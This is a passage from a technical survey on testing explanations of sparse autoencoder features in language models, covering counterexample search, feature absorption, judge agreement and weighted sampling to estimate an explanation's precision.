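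That range includes effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation. In the 14 main configurations, between 23% and 66% of the candidates showed a large effect, of at least 0.8 standard deviations. In one configuration, the insertions raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the average of 558 on real reasoning.

Inserted tokens reveal only missed activations. To find counterexamples as well, Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro write texts for up to 20 features per configuration that had not responded to the tokens. Gemini first proposed a pattern shared by the tokens and reasoning texts that activated a feature most strongly. In each round, it wrote five ordinary texts containing the pattern and five paraphrases of the reasoning. An ordinary text succeeded if it reached more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning, and a paraphrase succeeded if it stayed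 below 5% of that maximum. The process ended after three successes of each kind or after ten rounds.

One feature in Gemma-3-4B activated on reasoning with phrases such as "I need to" and "first". It also activated on advice that hikers first need to climb a ridge and then must cross a glacier. It did not activate on a paraphrase that removed the original text's planning language and began "Initial thoughts focused on why AI finds humor difficult." Gemini's resulting explanation was that the feature detects a way of describing necessary steps, whether mental or physical.

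None of the 248 features in the main configurations met the criteria. Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something other than reasoning. The loop took about two hours per configuration on one processor, or roughly six minutes per feature for a configuration with 20 features. At that pace, testing a million features would take more than 11 years.

The paraphrases are imperfect evidence because the procedure measures whether they activate the feature, but relies on Gemini to follow its instructions to preserve the reasoning. A sentence about somebody's initial thoughts, for example, is arguably more a description of reasoning than an instance of it.

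**A reason to expect cues.** Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might learn typical phrases instead of reasoning. They model the activation vector of a reasoning text as

$$h = a v_1 + b g ,$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of a recurring cue, such as the word "wait", and $g$ is a random vector of average squared length 1, spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. It stands for the many ways to express the same reasoning. With a sparsity penalty $\lambda$, the best code for this vector reduces the size of every coordinate by $\lambda/2$ and sets any coordinate smaller than that to zero.

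The cue survives because it is a single large coordinate, while the rest is spread over many small coordinates, most of which disappear. For example, if $a = b$, $\lambda = b/2$ and $k - 1 = 100$, the cue keeps three quarters of its size. The other coordinates are typically about $b/10$, well below the cut-off of $b/4$, and the paper's theorem limits their expected remaining energy to 1.4% of the original. Ma and colleagues present the model as motivation for their tests, since it leaves out much of how real SAEs learn.

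The criteria may be too strict. Three paraphrases out of fifty can disqualify a feature that activates on nearly all ordinary reasoning. Even Bricken and colleagues' feature for Arabic script might fail such a test, because it also misses some Arabic text. No feature passed in any configuration, so the results don't show that the procedure would recognise a genuine reasoning feature.

Ma and colleagues reply that the definition is strict on purpose. A feature that detects only the word "wait" can separate reasoning from other text very well. Amplifying it can also make a model write "wait" more often and change what follows, but that doesn't mean the feature represents reflection. They therefore treat a contrast in activations as a hypothesis until attempts to refute it have failed. They also limit their conclusion to single features selected by contrast. Other features may combine phrases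 with some aspect of reasoning, or a model may spread reasoning across many features.

The reply is convincing about the label. The label "reasoning" predicts that the feature will activate however the reasoning is worded, so a valid paraphrase that leaves the feature inactive refutes it. But the paraphrases don't show how often the label fails on ordinary reasoning, which anyone using the feature as a monitor would need to know.

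The results don't directly contradict Galichin and colleagues, who changed the model's output by amplifying features. Amplifying a feature for the word "wait" could lengthen a model's reasoning even if the feature doesn't represent reasoning. Two of the 14 main configurations use an SAE from Galichin and colleagues' project, and none of the 40 features tested in them met the criteria. However, Ma and colleagues selected those features by their own method. Ma and colleagues also amplified three features in another model. Accuracy on a mathematics test stayed at 27% for one feature and fell to 20% and 10% for the other two, while accuracy on a science test fell from 38% to between 14% and 33%.

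### How well models write difficult texts

In 2024, EleutherAI expected models to have trouble writing counterexamples, because they weren't good at writing negations or texts that almost contain a concept. This difficulty affects hard negatives more than counterexamples. A hard negative for "apologies" has to come close to an apology without being one, while a model writing a counterexample can write an actual apology and only has to leave out whatever else the feature requires.

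Newer evidence is more encouraging. Ma and colleagues report the number of rounds for 153 features. For three quarters of them, Gemini 3 Pro needed at most two rounds, or ten attempts, to find three paraphrases that suppressed the feature. Only three features reached the limit of ten rounds. But many of the 153 seem to depend on particular phrases, which are easy to avoid once the model has identified them.

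Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that models are generally worse at writing informative tests for abstract or context-dependent features. They used GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, which all now have stronger successors, so the gap may have narrowed.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) examines a related task, in which a model edits a text to change its own classification of it. According to the paper's subtitle, the resulting explanations are unreliable. The paper also stresses that the model must classify the edited text in a new conversation, because seeing its earlier answer could bias the result. For the same reason, the judge of a counterexample shouldn't see what the writer was trying to achieve.

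A language model that often fails to write real counterexamples can still be useful, because measuring the feature's activation on each text removes many of the failures. If one text in five is a real counterexample and attempts are independent, there is an 89% chance that ten texts include at least one. If one text in fifty is, the chance falls to 18%.

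## Deciding whether a counterexample is real and what it shows

A candidate text from a corpus search or a writing loop counts as a counterexample only if the explanation covers it, the feature is inactive on it, and it lies within the range of texts the explanation is about. Even then, the tester doesn't know why the feature was inactive. The explanation may be broader than the feature's concept, or the explanation may name the concept correctly but the feature may fail to activate on some examples of it.

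### Does the explanation cover the text?

Many explanations are too vague to settle whether a counterexample is real. Huang and colleagues list several from their audit of neurons. "Years, mostly from the 1980s and 2000s" makes no clear prediction about 1995, and "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not cover question marks. More than 30% of the explanations in the collection they audited contain the words "related to", and it is unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers pasta. Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead, which would settle such questions, but only for patterns that a program can recognise.

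When an explanation is written in English, the tester can start from its narrowest reasonable reading. If the explanation says "specifically periods", a period that doesn't activate the feature refutes both the narrow reading and the broad one, while a question mark that doesn't activate it refutes only the broad one. However, this rule rewards hedging, because an explainer could make every broad claim hard to refute by adding "specifically". The tester should therefore also report how many inactive texts fit only the broad reading.

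### Is the feature inactive?

The tester has to check the feature's activation on every token. In a language model that activation can depend only on the current token and the ones before it. If a text begins "Sorry, the bus broke down and I'm late", a feature for apologies for lateness can't respond to the lateness at "Sorry", but it can at "late". A tester who looked only at "Sorry" would record a false counterexample.

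The safest rule is to count an SAE feature as inactive on a text only when its activation is zero, because weak activations are hard to interpret. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes a feature that activates weakly on some texts with no meaningful connection to its apparent concept. A weak activation on a text that fits the explanation is therefore poor evidence for the explanation, but it doesn't refute it. The tester can keep such texts separate and check whether the conclusion changes if they count as inactive.

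A Top-K SAE keeps only the $k$ largest activations, so a feature with a positive value is still set to zero if $k$ other features have higher values. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured how often paraphrasing a text makes its active features inactive. In a GPT-2 SAE, 94% of the active features closest to the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. In an SAE that keeps 128 features, a paraphrase moved one feature from 128th to 155th. These rates may not hold for single tokens, because the researchers averaged each text's activation vectors before applying the SAE.

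A text that leaves the feature just below the cutoff still counts as a counterexample, but it is easy to dispute, so the tester should record the feature's rank.

A feature may also be inactive because the text is too short. Tian and colleagues found that many features stop activating when the texts that activate them are cut to ten tokens on either side of the active one. They also found that in about 30% of the texts a language model had written to activate a feature, five or fewer tokens came before the word that should have activated it. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but they failed more often than the rest.

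A simple control is to trim some known activating contexts to the candidate's length. If they stop activating the feature too, the candidate isn't evidence against the explanation. The tester can lengthen the candidate by restoring the preceding text if it came from a corpus, or by adding a neutral opening passage if it was written for the test. Naturally short texts, such as one-line messages, need no addition if the explanation is meant to apply to them.

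### Is the text within the explanation's range?

Explanations rarely state which languages or types of text they apply to. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) suggest one reason in *FADE*: a language model may name only the concept when a feature responds to it in English text, but also name the language when the text is in another language. "Apologies" may therefore mean "apologies in English". If a German apology leaves the feature inactive, it refutes the literal explanation, but perhaps not what readers took it to mean.

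Before searching for counterexamples, the tester should fix the range of text the explanation covers, including languages, sources and typical length. If nobody has stated a range, the explanation's literal wording determines it. Excluding German after seeing a German counterexample creates a new explanation, which needs its own test.

### How to judge the candidates

Coverage is the only check that depends on opinion, so it needs the most careful procedure:

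1. Before anyone sees the candidates, write down how to read vague words such as "related to" and whether a mention of something counts as an instance of it.
2. Mix the candidates with contexts that activate the feature and contexts that the explanation clearly doesn't cover. Otherwise the judges can guess that every text is inactive.
3. Show the judges only the explanation and the text. A judge who knows that the feature was inactive may look for reasons why the explanation doesn't apply.
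4. Have at least three judges independently rate each text as not covered, partly covered or clearly covered. Language models used as judges should come from different families, because copies of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes.
5. Measure how well the judges agree, and have each of them rate a few texts twice.
6. Accept a candidate only if every judge rates it as clearly covered. Set it aside if they disagree or choose the middle rating, and report how many were set aside.

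Puri and colleagues use the same kind of three-point scale and discard the middle ratings. They had several language models rate how clearly texts express a feature's description, then compared the ratings with GPT-4o's. The smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, matched 22% of GPT-4o's middle ratings and 21% of its clear ones. The table shows how often four larger models agreed with GPT-4o, broken down by GPT-4o's rating.

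| Model | GPT-4o: not expressed | GPT-4o: partly expressed | GPT-4o: clearly expressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 93% | 45% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 32% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 15% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77% | 10% | 70% |

These four models all agreed least on the middle rating, which supports setting those texts aside. But GPT-4o mini gave a different rating to a fifth of the texts that GPT-4o rated as clear, so one judge isn't enough. All these models date from 2024, and the comparison doesn't show whether people would agree with GPT-4o.

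Raw agreement can mislead, because two judges who accept most texts will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the judges agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two judges sort 100 candidates into covered and not covered. Both accept 60, both reject 20, and each accepts 10 that the other rejects. They agree on 80%. Since each accepts 70%, chance alone would produce agreement on $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$, so $\kappa$ is about 0.52.

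Assessors of search results often disagree more than the two invented judges do. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, compared different assessors' judgments of the same documents. The usual measure is overlap, the number of documents both assessors consider relevant divided by the number at least one considers relevant. Overlap was between 0.42 and 0.49 on one TREC collection, compared with 0.75 for the invented judges.

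The rankings of search systems hardly changed, however. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide on these experiments, gives an average Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.938 between rankings based on different judgments. The results were similar for other queries, measures and types of assessor. A second slide, NIST's *Compute Correlation among Rankings*, gives a $\tau$ of 0.956 between rankings based on a single judge and rankings based on adjudicated judgments. According to *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which repeats several such studies on newer collections, evidence that disagreement does little harm to evaluations goes back to 1968.

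Testers can rely on one judge when they compare two explainers on thousands of contexts, but they need several judges to reject a single explanation because of five counterexamples.

### Explanations that are too broad and features with gaps

In the previous section's invented example, a feature with the explanation "days of the week" activated on weekdays in schedules but not on "She was born on a Thursday." The explanation is too broad. Narrowing it to "days of the week in schedules" would fix it, because that short description separates the texts that activate the feature from the ones that don't.

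Suppose a feature activates on almost every word beginning with S but not on "short", and no general description separates "short" from the other words. The explanation "words beginning with S" correctly describes what the feature mostly responds to, but the counterexample still counts against it, as with the gaps in the Arabic feature. The tester could add "except 'short'", but each further gap would need another exception.

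The difference between a gap and a narrower concept is partly one of degree, since any gap counts as a narrower concept once somebody can describe it. In practice, if a short new description correctly predicts activations on texts that weren't used to write it, the old explanation was too broad.

An apparent gap may also reflect a human category that the model doesn't use. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) searched 36 SAEs for features that match the tokens beginning with each letter. The feature they selected matched its letter closely in only 5% of the 936 combinations of SAE and letter. In 55%, it activated on nearly all the tokens beginning with the letter, but the total number of tokens it activated on was typically 2.7 times as large and included many with the letter in second place. These features respond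 to something like "the letter near the start".

When a feature is inactive on a covered text, the tester should also look at which features are active instead. SAEs contain clusters of features for similar concepts that activate in different contexts, according to an article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread.

### Feature absorption

The case of "short" is a real one that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B and reported in *A is for Absorption*. One feature detects tokens that begin with S well, with an F1 of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". A feature that responds to variants of "short" activates instead. They call this feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one and also supplies the general feature's direction.

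Training for sparsity encourages this. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, $s$ for "begins with S" and $w$ for the word itself. Two separate features can rebuild it with an activation of 1 each. A single feature with the direction $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$ can rebuild it just as accurately with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. If the penalty is $\lambda$ times the total activation, the costs are

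$$2\lambda \quad \text{and} \quad \sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\,\lambda .$$

Leaving the general feature off reduces the SAE's penalty by 29%. In a Top-K SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ places for another feature.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause on artificial data with four known features. When these occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then let the second occur only with the first, as "short" occurs only with an initial S. The SAE's feature for the first became inactive whenever the second was present.

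They also checked that the "short" feature plays the same role as the general feature in Gemma. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise an initial S. The "short" feature's direction is only about a fifth as closely aligned with the probe as the general feature's, but its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching the "short" feature off strongly affected the model's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant effect after they removed the probe's direction from the feature.

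"A is for Absorption" measures absorption more widely by finding tokens that the first-letter probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features for that letter are inactive. It then measures each active feature's effect on the model's answer. A token counts as absorbed if one feature has a much larger effect than any other and that feature's direction is at least slightly aligned with the probe. Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, and more often in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where the effect is spread over several features or the general feature is weakly active. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has already moved the first-letter information to another token.

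Zhang and colleagues found that absorption explained only 19% of the tokens that a letter's feature missed across their SAEs, though it explained 50 to 71% in wide, sparse Top-K SAEs. Another cause was weak encoding, in which the model itself barely represents the concept on some texts. For example, features for the letter B missed Indonesian verbs beginning with "ber-". Of 84 such verbs that a probe still classified correctly, only one was absorbed.

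They also question whether the absorbing feature is a special case of the general one. In one SAE, the main feature for S missed 682 test tokens, and one other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, and only 56% of its tokens begin with S. None of the 7,067 absorbing features they found activated only within the general feature's tokens. A tester who searches only for narrower versions of the explained concept could therefore miss the absorbing feature. The study covers spelling in isolated tokens, so features for meaning may behave differently.

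The feature's rank helps distinguish these gaps from narrow misses. In Zhang and colleagues' Top-K SAEs with $k$ of at least 80, the general feature's median rank on tokens where only a more specific feature was active was between 500 and 2,900, so a small change in wording would not make it active.

### How often features miss their own kind of text

Testers can look for gaps without using an explanation. Tian and colleagues did this by having a language model imitate the texts that activate a feature. For each feature, they collected 15 short excerpts from two million tokens, ten with the strongest activations and five from the rest of the range. They gave GPT-4.1 mini the excerpts, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for new texts that kept what the examples had in common and varied only where the examples did. The feature's sensitivity is the share of ten new texts that activate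 it.

In early trials, the writer also received an automatic description of the feature. The resulting texts activated the feature less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Testers could therefore compare texts written from the explanation with texts written from examples. If only the texts written from examples activate the feature, the explanation is probably too broad. If neither set does, the feature probably has gaps. If both do, gaps may still exist outside the range of the examples.

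Tian and colleagues sampled 10,000 features from a million-feature SAE trained on Gemma 2 2B. They excluded features with too few activating texts and those that activated on less than 90% of their own shortened excerpts, which left 2,061. Of these, 1,347 had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9, but 82 of those 1,347 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or lower, and 23 had a sensitivity of 0.2 or lower. Eight activated on none of the new texts, though three of these may have failed because the texts began with the words meant to activate the feature.

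The new texts might have been poor imitations, so raters compared 102 texts against a feature's activating excerpts, without knowing where each text came from. All the features had high interpretability scores.

| Text | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the feature | 62 | 79% indistinguishable from the excerpts, one text unrelated |
| Real activating text | 24 | 83% indistinguishable |
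| Text written for a different feature | 16 | All weakly related or unrelated |

With only 24 real texts, a gap of four percentage points could easily be due to chance. The raters included one of the study's authors, but they didn't know which texts had failed. The result is good evidence that most failures were not the writer's fault. But the features could still depend on something people don't notice, in which case a more precise explanation might account for the failures.

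The requirement about shortened excerpts limits what the 6% means. In a related comparison of SAEs for the same model, the requirement excluded 51% of features at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of one million. In a separate set of smaller SAEs, average sensitivity was 0.83 without the requirement and 0.98 with it. Most apparent failures in that set came from features that didn't activate reliably on their own shortened texts. These features may need a longer context, so testing them on short texts can't show whether they have gaps.

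Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in the 65,000-feature SAEs to 0.85–0.87 in the million-feature ones. This fits the higher absorption in wide SAEs, but Tian and colleagues didn't test what caused the drop. They also found higher sensitivity when more features were active at once. Huang, Jiang and colleagues found the opposite for rare features. The share of these that stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65% to 50% when they raised $k$ from 32 to 128. The two studies used different texts and SAEs, and Tian and colleagues left out many rare features.

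### Scores that help to identify the cause

*FADE* scores an explanation on four measures because each responds to a different fault. Three concern the texts that activate a feature, and the fourth concerns the feature's effect on the model's output.

Clarity tests whether the explanation is precise enough to produce activating texts. A language model writes texts that express the described concept, and Puri and colleagues compare their activations with those on ordinary texts from a corpus. If $P$ is the probability that a random written text activates the feature more strongly than a random ordinary one, then

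$$\text{clarity} = |2P - 1| .$$

A score of 1 means the activations separate the two groups perfectly, and 0 means they don't separate them at all. For SAE features, a tie should count as half a win, because both texts often have an activation of zero. The formula as printed counts ties as zero, so an explanation whose texts never activate the feature would score 1. If ties count as half and the feature is almost never active on ordinary text, clarity is the share of written texts that activate it.

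Responsiveness applies the same formula to corpus texts. A language model rates 500 texts, including 50 of the most strongly activating, and the formula compares those that clearly express the concept with those that don't.

Purity asks whether the strongest activations belong to the concept. It ranks the same rated texts by activation and goes down the list. At every text that expresses the concept, it takes the share of texts so far that do, and then averages these shares. If the first, second and fourth of four texts express the concept, purity is

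$$\frac{1 + 1 + 3/4}{3} \approx 0.92 .$$

Puri and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on the expression "under one's belt" but has the description "belt". Clarity is low because texts written about belts seldom use the idiom. Responsiveness and purity are high because the texts with strong activations contain the word "belt". The sample presumably includes few texts about ordinary belts, which would lower these scores, just as a sample of top-activating and random texts seldom includes counterexamples.

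A feature described as the token "self" in object-oriented programming shows the same pattern. It has low clarity but a responsiveness of 0.93 and a purity of 0.81, and it is inactive on some occurrences of "self". Low clarity with high responsiveness and purity is therefore a warning sign of false positives. Features with gaps can also produce this pattern, so the tester still needs the comparison with texts written from examples.

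The average scores suggest that such problems are common. For an SAE with 16,000 features, Neuronpedia's explanations averaged 0.43 for clarity, 0.67 for responsiveness and 0.60 for purity. With 65,000 features, clarity fell to 0.29, while responsiveness fell only to 0.64 and purity to 0.56. Puri and colleagues suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, which makes each feature harder to describe precisely.

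### From the pattern of failures to the next step

A single counterexample seldom reveals its cause, so testers should look for a pattern across several.

| Observed pattern | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Judges disagree about coverage | Vague wording | Set the texts aside and make the wording precise |
| Known activating texts also fail at the same length | Missing context | Add preceding text and measure again |
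| Every failure is in one language or type of text | Unstated range | State the range and test the explanation again |
| A short description separates the failures from the activating texts | Explanation too broad | Narrow the explanation |
| Texts written from the explanation fail, but texts written from examples succeed | Explanation too broad | Compare the two groups to find the missing condition |
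| Low clarity, with high responsiveness and purity | Explanation too broad, or gaps in the feature | Have a model write texts from examples only |
| High clarity, with low purity | Missed activations: the feature also responds to something else | Look at strongly activating texts that the explanation doesn't cover |
| The failures seem arbitrary, and another feature supplies the missing direction | Absorption | List the exceptions and use both features together |
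| The feature ranks just below the Top-K cutoff | Narrow miss | Report it separately and try several paraphrases |
| No related feature is active, and a probe detects the concept only weakly | Weak encoding in the model | Record the gap and limit the range of the explanation |

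## Estimating precision from the counterexamples found

Counterexamples found by deliberate search refute an explanation but don't measure its precision. To estimate precision, the tester needs to sample contexts with known selection probabilities.

### What a success rate measures

In the invented test of "days of the week", six of the writer's 12 texts were counterexamples. This 50% success rate shows how easily that writer, with that feedback, can write counterexamples to the explanation. The explanation's precision would be high in a collection of bus timetables and low in a collection of novels, but the success rate would be 50% either way.

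If testers count an explanation as broken after a single counterexample, the result also depends on how long they keep trying. The same problem arises when people test language models for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model comply with harmful requests. In an example from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), an attack that works on 1% of attempts succeeds at least once in 60% of cases with 90 attempts and in 98% with 400. By the same arithmetic, if an explanation has a precision of 99%, 400 random covered texts would almost certainly include a counterexample.

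Judging errors add up in the same way. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of candidates and the errors are independent, 100 candidates have a 63% chance of producing at least one false counterexample. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that very high success rates can come from "harmful" prompts that aren't harmful. The equivalent error here is counting a text as a counterexample when the explanation doesn't cover it.

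### Weighting each judged context

Testers can still sample promising contexts more heavily if they correct for it. In *A Practical Sampling Strategy for Efficient Retrieval Evaluation*, Aslam and Pavlu explain the correction with a search engine's first 1,000 results, of which 250 are relevant. An evaluator who expects most relevant documents to be in the top half can sample that half three times as heavily and count each relevant document found there one third as much. The estimate is right on average even if the expectation is wrong. If all 250 are in the top half, sampling 500 documents this way gives a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for an evenly spread sample.

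For explanations, let $\pi_i$ be the probability that context $i$ enters the sample. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the explanation covers the context and 0 if not, and let $a_i$ be 1 if the feature is active on it and 0 if not. Each judged context then stands for $1/\pi_i$ contexts in the corpus. The Horvitz-Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey statistics, adds up these weights to estimate the number of covered contexts:

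$$\hat{C} = \sum_{i \in S} \frac{c_i}{\pi_i},$$

where $S$ is the sample. The estimated precision is the weighted number of covered contexts that activate the feature, divided by the weighted number of all covered contexts:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} c_i a_i / \pi_i}{\sum_{i \in S} c_i / \pi_i}.$$

Both totals are right on average. Their ratio has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows.

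The weights can be very unequal. Delisle and Tan drew their random inactive contexts from about 500,000 tokens of evaluation text, and almost any token could serve as the end of a context. Each of the 50 inactive contexts drawn per feature therefore represents roughly 10,000 others, while an active context of a rare feature may represent only itself.

The method works only if every context the explanation might cover has some chance of being selected. If the tester judges only search results, the other contexts have no chance of being selected, and no weighting can correct the resulting pooling bias.

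The sample can also include counterexamples found by deliberately searching the corpus. Aslam and Pavlu give hand-picked documents an inclusion probability of 1, so each one represents only itself in the estimate. If an adversary finds 40 counterexamples in a corpus, at least 40 exist, but that does little to narrow the estimate of precision if the explanation covers thousands of contexts.

### Three strata

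In this invented example, a corpus contains 1,000,000 contexts. The tester uses keyword and embedding searches to rank them by how likely the explanation is to cover them, and divides the ranking into three layers, or strata. The tester draws a random sample from each stratum, and judges decide which sampled contexts the explanation covers.

| Stratum | Contexts | Judged | Weight of each | Covered | Covered and active |
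|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 2,000 | 200 | 10 | 160 | 96 |
| Middle | 48,000 | 300 | 160 | 30 | 3 |
| Bottom | 950,000 | 500 | 1,900 | 0 | 0 |

The top stratum alone gives a precision of 96/160, or 0.60. Pooling all the judgments without weights gives 99/190, or 0.52. The weighted totals are very different:

| Stratum | Estimated covered contexts | Estimated covered and active contexts |
|---|---|---|
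| Top | 160 × 10 = 1,600 | 96 × 10 = 960 |
| Middle | 30 × 160 = 4,800 | 3 × 160 = 480 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6,400 | 1,440 |

The estimated precision is 1,440/6,400 = 0.225. Three quarters of the covered contexts are in the middle stratum, where the explanation is right only one time in ten. The unweighted figure doesn't reflect this because the tester sampled the top stratum 16 times as heavily.

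### How uncertain the estimate is

The weights also magnify chance. If four of the 30 covered contexts in the middle sample had been active instead of three, the estimate would have been 0.25. A standard approximation for the variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{P}) \approx \frac{1}{\hat{C}^2} \sum_h \frac{N_h^2}{n_h}\left(1 - \frac{n_h}{N_h}\right) s_h^2 ,$$

where stratum $h$ has $N_h$ contexts, of which the tester judged $n_h$, and $s_h^2$ is the variance of $c_i(a_i - \hat{P})$ within its sample. Here $s_h^2$ is about 0.21 in the top stratum, 0.010 in the middle and zero at the bottom. The standard error comes to 0.045, which gives a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.31. The middle stratum causes 95% of the variance, so extra judgments would narrow the interval most there.

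This interval treats the bottom stratum as if it certainly contained no covered contexts, when the tester has read only 500 of its 950,000. If a share $q$ of the stratum is covered, the chance that none of $n$ sampled contexts is covered is $(1-q)^n$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/n$. This is the rule of three. With $n = 500$, up to 0.6% of the stratum, or about 5,700 contexts, could be covered. If the feature is inactive on all of them, precision falls to

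$$\frac{1{,}440}{6{,}400 + 5{,}700} \approx 0.12 .$$

Allowing for this and for chance in the other strata gives a deliberately cautious range of about 0.08 to 0.31.

Search evaluation has the same problem when it estimates a system's recall, which corresponds to the precision of an explanation. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, considers a system that returns 1,000 relevant documents and misses 3,000 others among 100,000 unreturned documents, so its true recall is 0.25. When an evaluator judges 100 returned and 100 unreturned documents, the estimate averages 0.31, and it is 1 whenever the unreturned sample contains nothing relevant. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have an incentive to take small samples. People who test their own explanations have the same incentive.

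The usual symmetric interval also works badly with such small counts. Webber recommends adding half a document to the observed counts of both relevant and irrelevant documents in each group, then simulating plausible totals. A tester could do the same with covered and uncovered contexts. The bottom stratum would then average about 950 covered contexts across the simulations instead of none, and the interval would no longer be symmetric.

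If a language model judged about 4,450 more contexts from the bottom stratum and found none that the explanation covers, that would limit the unseen covered contexts to 640, a tenth of the current total. The judgments would cost about 26 cents per explanation at the price Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection.

The judges' accuracy is the bigger obstacle. If a judge wrongly accepts a single bottom context, the estimate gains 1,900 covered contexts and precision falls from 0.225 to 0.17. A judge who wrongly accepts 1% of the bottom stratum would add about 9,500 covered contexts. Several judges should therefore check every bottom context that one of them accepts.

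*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of *Beyond Top Activations*, reports a 13% error rate among paid raters and warns that even a small error rate can ruin scores for rare concepts. To address this, it combines the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept is to be present. Suppose two raters with that error rate independently say that the explanation covers a context. They are more than 99% likely to be right if 80% of similar contexts are covered, but only about 4% likely if one in 1,000 is. In the experiments, using an image model to supply the prior estimates cut the number of ratings needed to about a fifth.

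### Concentrating on inactive contexts

The three-stratum design makes poor use of the stored activations, and most of the uncertainty in its estimate comes from three active contexts in the middle sample. Separating active from inactive contexts before sampling is better.

Suppose the feature is active on 1,600 contexts: 1,000 in the top stratum, 500 in the middle and 100 in the bottom. The tester has judges read 100 of the active contexts and uses the other 900 judgments on inactive ones.

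| Group | Contexts | Judged | Covered | Estimated covered contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 1,600 | 100 | 90 | 1,440 |
| Inactive, top | 1,000 | 100 | 64 | 640 |
| Inactive, middle | 47,500 | 300 | 27 | 4,275 |
| Inactive, bottom | 949,900 | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Precision is now 1,440/6,355, or about 0.23, and the 95% interval narrows to 0.17–0.28. The original design would need about two and a half times as many judgments for an interval that narrow. The active group also gives a recall of 90/100, or 0.90.

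The bottom stratum is still a problem, but the stored activations narrow its possible effect on precision. Without them, 5,700 unseen covered contexts could have raised or lowered precision. The tester now knows that they would all be counterexamples, so they could only lower it, again to about 0.12.

### Choosing which contexts to judge

Methods for evaluating search have moved from sampling documents evenly towards sampling more heavily those that matter most to the estimate. They often estimate average precision, which *FADE* uses to measure purity and which requires the precision at the rank of each relevant document. In *Inferred AP*, Yilmaz and Aslam treat the judged documents as a random subset of the documents that matter, so they can estimate the precision at a given rank from the judged documents above it. Even sampling keeps this simple but needs many judgments. Aslam and Pavlu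 estimate that it needs about five times as many as an earlier, much more complicated method that samples with unequal probabilities.

Stratified sampling closes most of that gap. In *A simple and efficient sampling method for estimating AP and NDCG*, Yilmaz, Kanoulas and Aslam (2008) extended the approach to a second common measure and sampled more heavily near the top of the rankings. Aslam and Pavlu tested their own stratified method on TREC-8. With 200 judgments per query instead of 1,737, it ranked the systems in almost the same order as the full judgments did (Kendall's $\tau$ = 0.96). With 29 judgments, $\tau$ was 0.85, compared with 0.74 for an ordinary pool of the same size.

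The probabilities can also change during the search. In active sampling, which Li and Kanoulas (2017), in *Active Sampling for Large-scale Information Retrieval Evaluation*, introduced, the evaluator judges a few documents, estimates how good each search system is, and then samples more from the better ones. This resembles an adversary that returns to whatever has worked, except that it records every probability. If $p_t(i)$ is the chance of drawing item $i$ on draw $t$, the chance of drawing it at least once is

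$$\pi_i = 1 - \prod_t \big(1 - p_t(i)\big).$$

A context with a 0.1% chance of being selected on each of 100 draws and a 0.5% chance on each of the next 100 has $\pi_i \approx 0.45$, so it counts as about 2.2 contexts.

Li and Kanoulas compared active sampling with stratified sampling and with two greedy methods that look only for relevant documents. On seven TREC collections, active sampling had the smallest errors once evaluators had judged more than 3 to 5% of the pool. The greedy methods had systematic errors because they didn't correct for favoring relevant documents. But with fewer judgments, they were more accurate than either kind of sampling, whose estimates varied too much from one draw to the next. A tester who can make only a few dozen judgments may therefore do better to list the counterexamples than to publish a precision estimate.

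In their study of raters, Oikarinen and colleagues applied unequal sampling to explanations of neurons in image models. They estimated the correlation between activation and concept rather than precision. Having three raters label every image for a single explanation would cost about $600. They instead sampled images according to the neuron's activation and an image model's prediction of whether the concept was present, then weighted the results. This reached a similar error with about a thirtieth of the labels.

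Their sampling rule would have to change to estimate precision, because it favours images that activate the neuron strongly, while counterexamples are all inactive. For feature explanations, a tester could use a small language model to predict which inactive contexts the explanation covers, and sample those more often. Poor predictions would widen the interval but wouldn't bias the estimated totals, as long as every context had some chance of being selected.

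### Precision on other texts

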